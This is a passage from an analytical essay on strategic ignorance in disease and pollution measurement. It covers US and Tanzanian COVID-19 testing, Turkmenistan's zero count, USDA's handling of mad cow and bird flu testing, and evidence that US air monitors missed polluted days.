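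These remarks, which people often quote as evidence about testing, concerned where infected passengers would be, and therefore whether they would add to the national total. Good Morning America (2020) reported that Vice President Mike Pence said 21 of the 46 people tested on the ship had the virus and that everyone aboard would get a test. The ship docked in Oakland a few days later, according to The American Presidency Project. Trump's dislike of a higher count is documented, but officials did not follow his preference. Positivity rates also need careful interpretation. The 46 per cent rate among the first 46 people tested did not mean that nearly half the ship was infected, because they were not a random sample.

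Testing was scarce that week mostly because of a faulty test component and the CDC's wish to ration tests, and the ship had little to do with it. Steve Monroe of the CDC told reporters that one component of the agency's test had failed in some state laboratories, and that the agency had asked them to stop testing until it found the problem. The criteria for a test were strict. Monroe said the CDC had not wanted many people with similar symptoms but no known exposure to be tested. He also said it had never refused a request from a public health official, although a reporter replied that dozens of people with symptoms had been unable to get a test. It is speculation, but a president who liked low numbers may have had less reason to demand a faster repair.

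At the same event Trump said that many people with mild infections never saw a doctor, and that counting them would make the death rate look better. His arithmetic was right, since eleven deaths among 240 cases is 4.6 per cent, while eleven deaths among ten times as many cases would be under half a per cent. A leader worried about appearances could therefore want more testing or less, depending on whether the public was watching the number of cases or the death rate.

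At a rally in Tulsa in June 2020, Trump called testing "a double-edged sword" because more tests find more cases. "So I said to my people slow the testing down, please," he told the crowd (Trump, *Campaign Rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma*, 2020). White House advisers said he was joking (KFF Health News, *Joking Or Not, Trump's 'Slow The Testing Down' Statement Stands Out*, 2020). When asked about it three days later, Trump replied, "I don't kid" (Talking Points Memo, *Fauci Denies Being Told To Slow Down Testing For Coronavirus*, 2020).

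Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, testified that same day that to his knowledge nobody had told him or his colleagues to slow down testing. CBS News (2020) quotes him as promising "more testing, not less". Good Morning America reported that the other officials at the hearing also denied receiving such a request, and that states and localities did the testing, with mostly logistical support from the federal government. The president therefore could not have stopped the testing by giving his own staff an order, even if he meant what he said.

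Test volumes support the officials' account. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer group that compiled state data, recorded roughly 500,000 tests a day around the time of the rally and more than 750,000 a day by late July.

As Trump said, more testing finds more cases, but it was not the main reason cases were rising. The share of tests that came back positive rose from about 5 per cent in mid-June to about 8 per cent in mid-July. At 5 per cent, 500,000 tests find 25,000 cases and 750,000 tests find 37,500. At 8 per cent, 750,000 tests find 60,000. On these rounded figures, extra testing accounts for about a third of the increase from 25,000 to 60,000. The true share was probably smaller, because additional tests usually reach people who are less likely to be infected.

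The best evidence of an actual attempt to reduce testing is the CDC's change on 24 August to its advice for people who had been close to an infected person but had no symptoms. The agency now told them that they "do not necessarily need a test" unless they were at high risk or someone such as a doctor advised it. It posted the change without a public explanation, according to The Hill's *GOP lawmaker calls asymptomatic testing crucial after CDC revises guidance*. People without symptoms can spread the virus, so a thorough search would have included these contacts.

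Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, later told congressional investigators that she considered the change a deliberate effort to limit testing, and that tests then fell dramatically in late August and early September (Talking Points Memo, *House Investigation Uncovers Trump-Era COVID Chaos*). Brett Giroir, who led the administration's testing work, had said the week of the change that he expected the number of tests to rise.

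An Associated Press analysis found that daily tests were already declining in early August, before the new advice, and reported that long queues and slow results were putting people off. Giroir and other officials had acknowledged delays and shortages at a hearing on 31 July, according to Marco News' *Dr. Anthony Fauci, other top Trump aides acknowledge delays in COVID-19 testing* (2020). The advice therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have deepened it. Exhibits from Birx's interview with the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis show that the CDC revised the advice on 18 September to recommend tests for close contacts again. By late October the country was doing more than a million tests a day.

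Birx testified that the intention was to test less, though Giroir's statement contradicts hers. The motive is less clear. According to a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, White House adviser Scott Atlas pressed for the change as part of a strategy of herd immunity, which meant letting the virus spread among people at low risk until enough of them were immune. Someone who believed in that strategy would see little use in finding healthy young people with the virus, since there was no plan to isolate them. That is a disagreement about the value of testing, however mistaken, rather than a wish to avoid bad figures. Trump's remarks in Tulsa make a wish to avoid bad figures plausible too, but their link to the August advice is an inference.

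The treaty probably had little to do with this. The United States was already reporting cases, and Trump spoke about public opinion, not about the WHO or trade bans. The harm from reporting, as used in the earlier inequality, was political, and he would have faced it without any international duty to report.

Excess deaths indicated a heavier toll than confirmed cases alone. The CDC estimated about 299,000 excess deaths between late January and early October 2020, about two-thirds of them with COVID-19 recorded as a cause. The rest included people who died of undiagnosed infections and people who died because they had put off treatment for something else, but the figures do not show how many were in each group.

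### Tanzania

Tanzania's government stopped publishing national figures at the end of April 2020. Its last update raised the total to 480 cases, from 284 a week earlier. A few later reports from Zanzibar brought it to 509, with 21 deaths, and the total then stayed at that level for more than a year.

President John Magufuli explained this in early May by saying that officials had secretly sent the national laboratory samples from a goat and a papaya, labelled with human names, and that some had come back positive. He suspended the head of the laboratory. The director of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, an African Union agency, rejected the suggestion that the tests were unreliable.

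Laboratory mistakes such as contamination can produce false positives. A government that honestly doubted its laboratory could have sent some samples abroad to be retested and published the results with a warning. It could also have kept publishing hospital admissions and deaths, which would have given some idea of the epidemic even if every test was suspect. Magufuli instead declared in June that prayer had rid the country of the virus, and he had argued throughout for keeping the economy open.

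A shortage of tests is also a poor explanation for Tanzania's record. Tanzania had fewer laboratories and less money than the United States, and the African antibody surveys suggest that it would have missed most infections whatever its president wanted. But poverty explains a low count better than the lack of any count, because a ministry that can afford only 100 tests a day can still publish the results.

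The timing is also suspicious, since publication stopped soon after the total had risen by more than two-thirds in a week. It is reasonable to infer that Magufuli wanted to avoid bad figures, but this is not documented as Trump's preference is. Magufuli may have sincerely believed that the tests were worthless and that publishing their results would cause needless panic. If the laboratory kept producing results that the government withheld, this was partly concealment.

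Other countries' tests of travellers contradicted the claim that the virus had gone. In February 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that a number of Tanzanians had tested positive after travelling abroad, and he asked the government to resume reporting. That month, tests in Angola found a heavily mutated form of the virus in three travellers from Tanzania. These results showed that people were still catching the virus, but they covered too few travellers to estimate how many. Excess deaths cannot provide a reliable estimate either, because Tanzania had no adequate monthly death figures for the period and any national estimate rests largely on modelling.

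Magufuli died in March 2021. His successor, Samia Suluhu Hassan, appointed a committee of experts, which recommended that Tanzania publish its figures again, and the government began to do so that summer. The laboratories and the budget had changed little in those few months, so the return of the count under a new president suggests that the earlier obstacle was mainly a political decision.

### Turkmenistan

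Turkmenistan has never reported a case of COVID-19. It has about six million people by its own estimates and borders Iran, Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, all of which had large outbreaks. The government closed its borders early, which could have delayed the virus, but nobody has convincingly explained how it could have kept the virus out for years.

A WHO team visited Turkmenistan in July 2020. It confirmed no infections but advised the government to act as though the virus were circulating. Around the same time, the health ministry told people to wear masks, giving dust as the reason. Exiled journalists collected the names of dozens of people who, they said, had died of the disease. Their reports are hard to check from abroad and come from critics of the government, but it is harder to believe that the country had no infections.

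The usual numerical checks are of little help in judging Turkmenistan's case counts. If a state reports thousands of tests and no positive results, its positivity rate is zero, which would be reassuring only if outsiders could trust the tests. Turkmenistan has published neither a credible antibody survey nor the monthly death counts needed to calculate excess mortality, so estimates of its death toll depend on models built with other countries' data.

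The government's motive is unknown. It may have avoided testing people who were likely to be infected, or its laboratories may have found the virus and not reported it, which would be concealment. Weak laboratories could explain missed cases in the first months but hardly a total of zero after several years. In August 2020, WHO's regional director for Europe announced that Turkmenistan's president had agreed to let WHO take samples to laboratories abroad. This would have checked the official count and required little of the country, but more than a year later WHO had published no results.

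## Testing cattle for mad cow disease and bird flu

Farmers and agriculture ministries also choose how hard to look for disease. Finding one infected animal can put a farm under quarantine and close foreign markets to every other farm in the country. But the benefits of an early warning go mostly to other farms and to people who eat the meat or work with the animals.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has responded to this problem in opposite ways. In 2004 it refused to let a meat company test all its cattle for mad cow disease. In 2024 it made milk testing for bird flu compulsory.

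### One cow in Alberta

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a fatal disease that destroys the brains of cattle. They catch it from feed that contains the remains of infected animals. People can probably catch a similar disease from infected beef. About 190 people had died of it by 2006, nearly all of them residents of the United Kingdom, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (D.C. Circuit, 2008).

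In May 2003, Canadian officials announced that a cow from northern Alberta, dead for nearly four months, had had BSE. According to a magazine report in The Canadian Encyclopedia, more than 1,000 cows were for sale that morning at the cattle auction in Olds, Alberta. Within minutes of the news, buyers withdrew their offers and farmers took their animals home. The United States closed its border to Canadian beef and had partly reopened it by September, but The Western Producer's *‘Triple S’ scenario is worst fears realized* (2003) predicted that cattle producers would go on losing millions of dollars, if not billions.

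Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, told a meeting of western governors in Montana that the farmer, Marwyn Peaster, should have disposed of the cow at home instead of sending it to slaughter. "Any self-respecting rancher would have shot, shovelled and shut up," he said, according to The Western Producer's *Klein’s BSE comment questioned*. The phrase, usually given as "shoot, shovel and shut up", was already in circulation, and Ralph Goodale, a federal cabinet minister, had used it in a letter to the Saskatchewan press.

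Burying a staggering cow to avoid learning whether it had BSE is strategic ignorance. A court would probably not treat it as willful blindness, though, because BSE is so rare that almost every staggering cow has something else.

Klein's remark is good evidence that a senior politician understood the incentive and sympathised with it, but weak evidence of what ranchers did, because nobody can count any cows they buried. Individual ranchers bear only a small part of the loss from a national export ban, so they have less to lose from a test than the industry as a whole. But they still have a reason not to test, because neighbours who lose their market would know whom to blame.

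By January 2004 Klein wanted more testing. DNA tests had just traced an infected cow in Washington State to Alberta, and he was considering testing about 30,000 animals a year, more than 30 times the province's existing number, according to eFeedLink's *Alberta Considers Testing All Cattle For BSE* (2004). Alberta had already suffered most of the damage that a positive result could do, and a long run of negative results might now help win customers back.

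### How many cattle to test

The discovery of the infected cow in Washington State in December 2003 closed many foreign markets to American beef, as the Alberta cow had to Canadian beef. Close to forty countries reacted, and most of them soon banned American beef, including Japan, South Korea and Mexico, three of the four largest buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Testing of Mad Cow Disease*.

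USDA responded by testing far more cattle. Before 2004 it aimed to test 12,500 a year, according to an audit by the department's inspector general (USDA OIG). The enhanced programme began in June 2004, covered more than 750,000 cattle in 26 months and found two cases, one in Texas and one in Alabama. In July 2006 the department announced a cut to about 40,000 tests a year, and in 2016 it cut the number again, to 25,000, according to a USDA page on the programme.

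| Period | Cattle tested for BSE per year |
|---|---|
| Before 2004 | 12,500 (goal) |
| June 2004 to August 2006 | about 350,000 |
| After the 2006 cut | about 40,000 |
| Since 2016 | 25,000 |

Americans slaughter more than 30 million cattle a year, so 40,000 is about 0.1 per cent of the total, not about 1 per cent as the D.C. Circuit said.

Such a small sample can still be informative if it concentrates on the animals most likely to be infected. The enhanced programme mainly tested cattle that were sick, unable to walk or already dead. When USDA announced the programme, it calculated that about 268,000 tests would detect BSE with 99 per cent confidence even if only one adult cow in 10 million had it.

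Suppose a country has 45 million adult cattle and five of them have BSE, all among the 450,000 that are visibly ill or have died on the farm. If officials test 270,000 animals chosen at random from that group, they have a 40 per cent chance of missing any given infected animal and about a 1 per cent chance (0.4⁵) of missing all five. If they instead choose 270,000 at random from the whole national herd, the chance of missing all five is 97 per cent.

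The same calculation partly justifies the later cut in testing. If one adult cow in a million had BSE, there would be 45 infected animals in the high-risk group, and 40,000 tests would have a more than 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. If there were only five, that many tests would probably miss them all. USDA had concluded from the enhanced programme that fewer than one adult cow in a million was infected. It described the new level of testing as ten times the international standard and said it had never aimed to find every case.

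The cut came after a very large search had found almost nothing, so its timing is not suspicious. The enhanced programme was weaker in how it obtained animals, because, according to a later USDA OIG audit, industry participation was voluntary. If ranchers buried their most suspicious cows, as Klein recommended, even a large sample of the remaining sick cattle could miss the disease.

### Creekstone Farms

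Creekstone Farms, a Kansas company that slaughtered about 300,000 Black Angus cattle a year, said the export bans were costing it $200,000 a day. That is $73 million a year, or more than $240 per animal. In early 2004 it decided to test every animal for BSE and asked USDA for permission to buy the test kits.

USDA refused, and in March 2004 it restricted the sale and use of BSE kits to laboratories it had approved. Creekstone then proposed, at a USDA official's suggestion, that its plant serve as a branch of Kansas State University's approved laboratory. The department rejected that too, saying that BSE testing was "an inherently governmental function".

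The department's main scientific argument was that most cattle are slaughtered too young for the rapid test to detect infection reliably. The test uses brain tissue from a dead cow and gives a result in about eight hours, but it works only once abnormal proteins have built up to a high concentration, usually two to three months before symptoms appear. Symptoms take two to eight years to develop, five on average. A calf infected soon after birth would therefore typically test negative until it was nearly five years old, and most American cattle go to slaughter before they are two. USDA said testing healthy young cattle had no food safety value and would probably produce false negatives. It also said a private marketing programme was inconsistent with its duty to maintain confidence in American beef at home and abroad.

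Larger meat companies also opposed Creekstone's plan. They feared that if one company advertised that it had tested all its beef, the others would have to pay for the same tests, according to an Associated Press report (Apuzzo 2008, *Court*). The models of voluntary disclosure predict this pressure on sellers who publish no results.

Creekstone sued in 2006. The case depended on the Virus-Serum-Toxin Act, which Congress passed in 1913 after reports that farmers were buying useless serum against hog cholera. The Act covers products for the "treatment" of domestic animals. A district court ruled for Creekstone on this point in 2007 because it reasoned that testing a dead animal for an incurable disease could not be treatment.

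In August 2008 the appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson accepted the department's definition of treatment, which includes diagnosis, and noted that the tests help officials trace the disease and destroy infected remains. Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented because he thought the department had stretched the law. He answered its warning about false assurance by saying that Creekstone only wanted to show foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as beef from their own countries.

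The court ruled only on whether USDA had the power to control the kits. Neither side had asked for judgment on Creekstone's claim that the refusal was arbitrary, so that claim went back to the lower court.

USDA was right that a negative test on a 20-month-old animal means little. That was a good reason to stop Creekstone from calling its beef BSE-free, but the department could have required a label explaining the test's limits. USDA refused a search almost as large as the national programme, which Creekstone had offered to pay for, but this is only weak evidence that the department preferred not to know. It was about to multiply its own tests, on animals far more likely to have the disease, and Creekstone's tests would probably have found nothing. USDA's concern for confidence in American beef suggests that it wanted to control who tested for the disease and who announced the results.

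### Bird flu in dairy herds

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, passed from wild birds to dairy cattle in the Texas Panhandle in late 2023. Officials identified it in the cattle in March 2024. Infected cows eat less and give less milk, which may be thick or discoloured, but most recover. Pasteurisation kills the virus, so a farm can usually keep selling milk from its healthy cows.

A farmer therefore gains little from a positive test. There is no cure, and a positive result may lead to a quarantine, paperwork and visits from officials. Other people gain more from knowing about an infection, because the virus spreads to other dairies and to poultry farms, where it has contributed to the loss of millions of birds. It can also infect the workers who milk the cows.

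Early evidence suggested that many infections were going unreported. In April 2024 the Food and Drug Administration found fragments of the bird flu virus in about one in five samples of milk from shops, when officials knew of only a few dozen infected herds. Processors mix milk from many farms, so the share of infected herds could have been lower than one in five, but a few dozen herds seemed too few to explain the result.

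USDA then offered farms a voluntary programme of weekly milk tests. Farms that kept testing negative could move cows to other states without the usual test on individual animals. By the end of the summer, only a few dozen of the country's roughly 25,000 dairies had joined. One likely reason is that farmers feared a positive result. Weekly sampling also takes work, and many farms had no plans to send cows to another state. Some owners may have worried about how visits from officials would affect immigrant workers.

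Compensation made a positive result less costly. From May 2024 an infected farm could claim up to $28,000 over 120 days for expenses such as veterinary care and protective equipment. From July a disaster programme also covered up to 90 per cent of the value of lost milk. Payment for lost milk required a laboratory-confirmed infection, so a farmer whose cows were already sick now had a reason to test them. Enrolment was low despite these payments, which suggests that either the money was too little or lost income was not the farmers' main concern.

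The rules for poultry farmers are different. USDA pays for birds it orders killed but not for those that die of bird flu first, so farmers have a reason to report outbreaks quickly.

### Testing cows before they travel

In April 2024, USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) imposed the first compulsory measure, requiring tests on lactating dairy cattle before they crossed a state line. Owners of herds with a positive result had to give officials information, including where their animals had been, according to Dairy Herd Management's *H5N1 Mandatory Testing For Interstate Movement Of Dairy Cattle In Effect*. Farmers did not have to test cows they kept at home or sold within the state.

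The order was also weak where it applied, because it required tests on no more than 30 animals per shipment. If four cows in a shipment of 200 are infected, a random sample of 30 will miss all four slightly more than half the time. According to the United States Animal Health Association's *2026 Resolution 23* (2026), Texas and Utah received cattle from Idaho in May 2026 that had passed the 30-cow test, but other animals in the shipments had the virus and infected the herds they joined.

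The resolution also cites an ongoing study at six infected California dairies. Of 220 cows sampled, 12.7 per cent tested positive, and all of these were already sick. Farmers are not allowed to ship cows with symptoms, so the order required tests on the cows least likely to test positive.

### Sampling the milk

A farm's bulk tank holds milk from the whole herd, and a silo at a processing plant holds milk from many farms. Cows infected with bird flu shed so much virus that a laboratory can often detect it in pooled milk. USDA estimates that testing a bulk tank sample has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the virus in the week before any cow looks ill.

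Colorado ordered every licensed dairy to submit weekly bulk tank samples in July 2024, and within weeks the tests found infected herds that nobody had reported. On 6 December, the federal government ordered the collection of raw milk samples nationwide, as DTN/Progressive Farmer's *USDA Calls for Milk Testing Order* (2024) reported. This began the National Milk Testing Strategy. In its first stage, officials monitor silos at processing plants, so they can find signs of infection without waiting for a farmer to volunteer. If they find any, they work with the state to identify the infected herds, respond to the outbreak and show that the virus has gone.

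APHIS's *The Facts about USDA’s Updated HPAI Testing Guidance for Lactating Dairy Cattle* (2026) credits the strategy with finding the virus in Arizona, Nebraska, Nevada and Wisconsin. The agency says the April 2024 order alone would have missed it in three of those states. In Nevada, a silo sample led officials to a version of the virus that had jumped from wild birds to cattle in a separate event. A farmer had little reason to look for it and would have gained nothing by finding it first.

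The strategy also counts a state as "Unaffected" only if continuing tests show that its herds are free of the virus, so an absence of reported cases is not enough. California had no dairies under quarantine in April 2026 but remained "Affected" because it had not completed the required negative tests, according to the state's agriculture department (CDFA, 2026).

That month APHIS announced that cattle from Unaffected states no longer needed a test before crossing state lines. *Bird Flu Spreads Amid Worrying Cuts to Federal Agency Oversight* (Millstein 2026) criticised the department for loosening its rules while the virus was spreading. The agency replied to such criticism that it was dropping a weak test and keeping a stronger one, since states must keep sampling milk monthly to stay Unaffected. The evidence from Idaho and California supports the agency's claim that milk sampling is the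 stronger test, but dropping the cow tests still removed a second check.

The rule gives states a reason to keep looking for the virus. Farmers must test cattle before moving them if their state finds the virus or stops sampling, and they are exempt only while the state's results remain negative. A state could still prefer a less thorough search, so it matters that federal officials set the standards for sampling.

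Farms in other states could still use the 30-cow test. In October 2026 the United States Animal Health Association urged USDA to replace it with two negative bulk tank tests, at least seven days apart, in the two weeks before shipment.

### Better detection and real spread

As with COVID-19, a rising count of infected herds can reflect more testing or more infection. The national total is a poor guide to the effect of the December 2024 order because cases peaked in 2024, mostly in California, which was already testing milk widely before the order. The evidence of better detection is clearer in Arizona, Nebraska, Nevada and Wisconsin, where sampling revealed infections that the older rule would mostly have missed.

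By October 2026, 41 states were Unaffected. The virus then returned, and by mid-November it had reached dairy herds in 22 states, after Washington, Indiana and Oregon reported their first cases within five weeks, according to Avian Flu Diary's *Oregon ODA Reports Its First Outbreak of HPAI H5 In Dairy Cattle* (2026). Hassanein (2026), in *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds*, put the total since 2024 at more than 1,200 cases, counted by herd, including 146 in 2026.

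The rise in bird flu cases at Washington dairies reflected real spread. The state had run more than 7,000 surveillance tests over two years, all negative, before it confirmed the virus at two Yakima County dairies on 8 October, as Avian Flu Diary reports. Three weeks later the count was 27 dairies, according to OPB's *Bird flu spreads to Washington dairy farms* (2026). By 5 November it was 43, out of about 60 in the two affected counties, as estimated in the livestock disease newsletter *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review* (Hogvet51, 2026). A sudden improvement in testing could not explain that increase after so many negative results.

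Officials found the outbreak's first two infected herds because cows had symptoms, not through milk tests. Monthly sampling may be too slow when an infection can spread through most of a district's herds in four weeks. Routine monitoring did find a later case in Grant County, according to *Washington Reports New H5N1 Dairy Herd Case* (Martin, 2026).

Genetic sequencing indicated that the virus had come from Idaho, probably with cattle. Idaho had reported 66 infected herds in 2026, more than any other state, but none between early September and November. Hogvet51 suspects that the virus was circulating unnoticed in large Idaho herds. This suggests a gap in detection, but the record contains no sign that Idaho's farmers or officials were avoiding a positive result.

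Finding infected people is harder because workers have to come forward, whereas officials can sample a milk silo without anyone's consent. A dairy worker in Yakima County died in November after exposure to infected cattle, the country's third death from the virus, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Washington dairy worker dies from HPAI* (2026). The United Farm Workers union told Hassanein that officials were probably undercounting infections among farm workers in the state because immigration enforcement discouraged workers from dealing with health services. Employers may also prefer not to know about infections, since a human case brings health investigators to the farm and obliges the government to notify WHO.

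### Why one department took both approaches

USDA restricted private testing for mad cow disease, whose discovery had closed foreign markets, but required testing for bird flu, which had disrupted exports far less. One would expect this from a department that gave heavy weight to losses in the beef trade. Bird flu could still become more damaging to exports. *USDA Urged to Expand H5N1 Protection in Dairy Herds* (Martin, 2026) reports that industry leaders warn foreign buyers may impose new restrictions if the virus continues to circulate.

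But the diseases also differ in ways that would lead a department with no interest in exports to the same policies. BSE does not normally pass from cow to cow, and a ban on the feed that carries it protects cattle whether or not anyone finds the next case. Bird flu can infect a neighbouring herd within days, so an early result is worth much more. The BSE test was also nearly useless in the young cattle that Creekstone wanted to test, while the milk test can detect bird flu before a cow looks ill. Since the cost to exports and the value of the test favoured the same choices, comparing the two policies cannot show which mattered more to the department.

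## Air pollution monitors that stop on polluted days

Many air pollution monitors run until someone stops them, unlike bird flu tests, which a farmer has to order. In the United States, state and local governments operate these monitors, and the readings determine whether their areas break federal air standards. A government that expects dirty air tomorrow therefore has a reason not to monitor the air that day. Economists have looked for signs of this in the timing of gaps in the data.

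### How missing days help a county

EPA uses the states' readings to classify counties as in "attainment" (meeting the standards) or "nonattainment". One of the main pollutants is PM2.5, particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. For most of the years the research covers, a county broke the PM2.5 standards if its three-year average exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, or if the level on roughly its eighth-worst day of each year, averaged over three years, exceeded 35.

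Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) explain in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that nonattainment is expensive. The state must plan emission cuts plant by plant, and new factories must install the cleanest available technology, whatever it costs.

A monitor must usually collect at least 75 per cent of its scheduled samples each quarter, and EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. A county gains little by recording less than that, because EPA can find a PM2.5 violation from as few as 11 days of readings in a quarter. It gains more if its monitor misses the most polluted days. Suppose the PM2.5 level is 12 micrograms per cubic metre on 80 days of a quarter and 40 on the other ten. The average is 15.1, just over the annual limit. If the monitor misses five of the ten polluted days, the average falls to 13.6, although the monitor still recorded 94 per cent of the quarter.

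The EPA treats gaps more harshly in its Acid Rain Program, a trading scheme for power plant emissions. If a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor records data for less than 90 per cent of hours, the plant must fill the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Monitors in the programme have recently recorded data more than 99 per cent of the time.

### The firehouse monitor in Jersey City

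In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for five days. The closure, which they called a traffic study, turned out to be political retribution. A PM2.5 monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap since it was installed a decade earlier.

The campaign group PEER pointed out that the monitor's earlier outages had been very short. EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction. Its regional head said that the state had followed the rules and that pollution had not exceeded health standards, according to the blog EnviroPolitics. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so anyone who stopped the monitor to hide the traffic jam must have already known of the plan. Zou told Resources for the Future, a research institute, that we would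 probably never know what happened.

Mu and colleagues asked instead whether the monitor regularly missed polluted days. To find out, they needed to know when officials expected bad air. Local governments issue public alerts, often a day ahead, when their own forecasts predict unhealthy pollution. In many states, the agency that makes the forecasts also runs the monitors. An alert therefore shows which day officials expected to be polluted, before anyone had measured the air. Actual pollution would be a poorer marker, because the monitor has no reading for the days it missed and officials can act only on what they expect.

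An official who read such a forecast and switched off the monitor would come close to willful blindness as the Supreme Court defines it.

Jersey City had 21 alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. Mu and colleagues checked whether the monitor recorded data on each day from 30 days before each alert to 30 days after it. They compared the week centred on the alert with days at least 11 days before or after it. The monitor normally recorded data on 88 per cent of days. During alert weeks the rate was 10 percentage points lower, and on the day of the alert it was nearly 29 points lower, a fall of about a third.

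To test how easily chance could produce such a difference, the researchers gave the 21 alerts random dates and recalculated the difference for the surrounding weeks, repeating this 5,000 times. Only 1.4 per cent of the random versions produced a difference as large as the real one. The sample is small, though, and the fall on alert days amounts to about six more missing days than usual out of 21.

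### Testing 1,359 monitors

Mu and colleagues then applied the test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, covering six pollutants between 2004 and 2015. The usual threshold flags one in 20 untampered monitors by chance, so about 68 would look suspicious even if nobody had tampered with any of them.

The test flagged 159 monitors, or 11.7 per cent. The excess came from monitors that recorded less, not more, around alerts. Mu and colleagues also used a stricter method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged monitors to about 5 per cent. That left about 70 monitors, or 5.2 per cent. The great majority of monitors therefore showed no clear sign of recording less on polluted days.

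More than half of the 159 flagged monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas, each with at least four. Mu and colleagues counted these clusters before applying the stricter cut-off, so it helps to compare them with the number expected by chance. The first four areas in the table are among the 14, and the last two are not.

| Metropolitan area | Monitors tested | Monitors flagged | Expected by chance |
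|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 86 | 23 | 4.3 |
| Houston | 49 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Fresno | 32 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Los Angeles | 72 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Philadelphia | 51 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Chicago | 29 | 1 | 1.5 |

Phoenix and Houston stand out, while Los Angeles is on the list mainly because it has many monitors. Mu and colleagues interpret the clustering as a sign of state or local government influence. But monitors in one city share alerts, weather and often maintenance staff, so 23 flagged monitors in Phoenix are weaker evidence than 23 unrelated ones would be.

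Monitors were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged if their county had been in nonattainment at some point during the period, as one would expect if officials were avoiding penalties.

### Heat, maintenance and power cuts

Pollution alerts often coincide with hot, still weather, which might also make equipment fail. Several of the areas with clusters, including Phoenix, Houston and Fresno, have very hot summers. Mu and colleagues trained machine learning models to predict missing days from temperature, rain, wind and extreme weather. None did better than a rule that always predicted "not missing". The same models should have detected any effect of power cuts caused by heat or storms. Weather is therefore unlikely to be a general explanation, although the test could have missed a slight effect at a few badly cooled sites.

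Dirty air should not stop the monitors, because every official PM2.5 monitor can measure daily levels of at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and more than 99 per cent of readings were below 100. Failed quality checks are also a poor explanation, because they usually remove weeks of data, whereas the flagged monitors had short gaps around alerts.

Maintenance is harder to rule out. Two EPA specialists who saw the results suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies might be taking monitors offline to service them before a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues replied that any such servicing had made the monitors miss the peaks it was meant to prepare them for. That is a good argument that the data understate pollution, but it does not establish the agencies' motive. They may have scheduled maintenance badly, which would make them more like the careless plant manager than the strategically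 ignorant one.

As another check, independent of alerts, Mu and colleagues estimated PM2.5 on missing days from other monitors within 20 miles, and separately from a model that used satellite data. At the flagged monitors, very high levels were more common on missing days than on recorded ones. About 23 per cent of the missing days would have exceeded 15 micrograms, and 2.7 per cent 35 micrograms. At other monitors, missing and recorded days were similar. Random breakdowns could not produce this pattern, but an agency that serviced its monitors only before forecast episodes could produce some of it.

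The method is most useful for identifying monitors to investigate. The EPA specialists accepted this use, and said it was worth telling local agencies that their data looked "different", even if the agencies had done nothing wrong.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

Many particle monitors do not run every day. Technicians have to collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory, so EPA lets some sites take one sample every six days, which roughly halves the cost. EPA has published the sampling dates a year in advance. Polluters and local governments could therefore reduce pollution on those dates without tampering with a monitor.

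Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily NASA satellite measurements of airborne particles to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Across 1,193 sites monitored every sixth day from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. It was level across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the monitored one. Weather has no six-day cycle, and the monitoring day falls on each day of the week in turn, so it is hard to think of an innocent cause.

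The dip in pollution on monitored days did not appear at sites that sampled every day. It also disappeared at 490 sites after monitoring ended, because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. The average dip was small, but it exceeded 7 per cent in counties where the previous month's PM2.5 level had been above the annual limit.

The satellite measures the air over a whole district, so its readings cannot show who cut emissions. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which usually run well below capacity and can shift production by a day. Local governments may have helped by issuing pollution alerts, which ask people to drive less. They were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 alerts in the data.

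This differs from switching a monitor off because nobody had to avoid learning anything. The six-day monitors took their samples on schedule, and the readings could be accurate, but the sampled days were unusually clean. Mu and colleagues tested only monitors that were supposed to run daily, so the six-day schedule does not explain their results.

EPA's inspector general later examined both problems and reported, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), that PM2.5 was about 4 per cent higher when some daily monitors were down, and 9 per cent higher on the days off at sites that sample every third day. Zou had found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent at sites on that schedule, too small to distinguish from zero, so the size of the effect is unsettled. The inspector general said the results did not show "malicious behavior at any specific site" but did show a risk of underreported pollution.

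The inspector general recommended restricting who sees the schedule and using other measurements to check suspicious sites, and EPA agreed (EPA Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, 2025). EPA already held data it could have used to look for the problem earlier. It had done so at least once, in a 2022 review of missing data from 2002 to 2018, an official from the inspector general's office told Federal News Network (*Does your air quality data tell the whole story?*, 2026).

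### Outside firms in China

An obvious response is to take the monitors away from local governments, as China did in 2016. City leaders' careers depended partly on air quality, and some local officials had gone beyond missing measurements to falsifying them. They sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers.

The central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose the firms, paid them itself and assigned each one cities scattered across several provinces, so that none would grow close to local officials. But cities could still buy other equipment and services from the same firms, such as extra monitoring stations for industrial zones.

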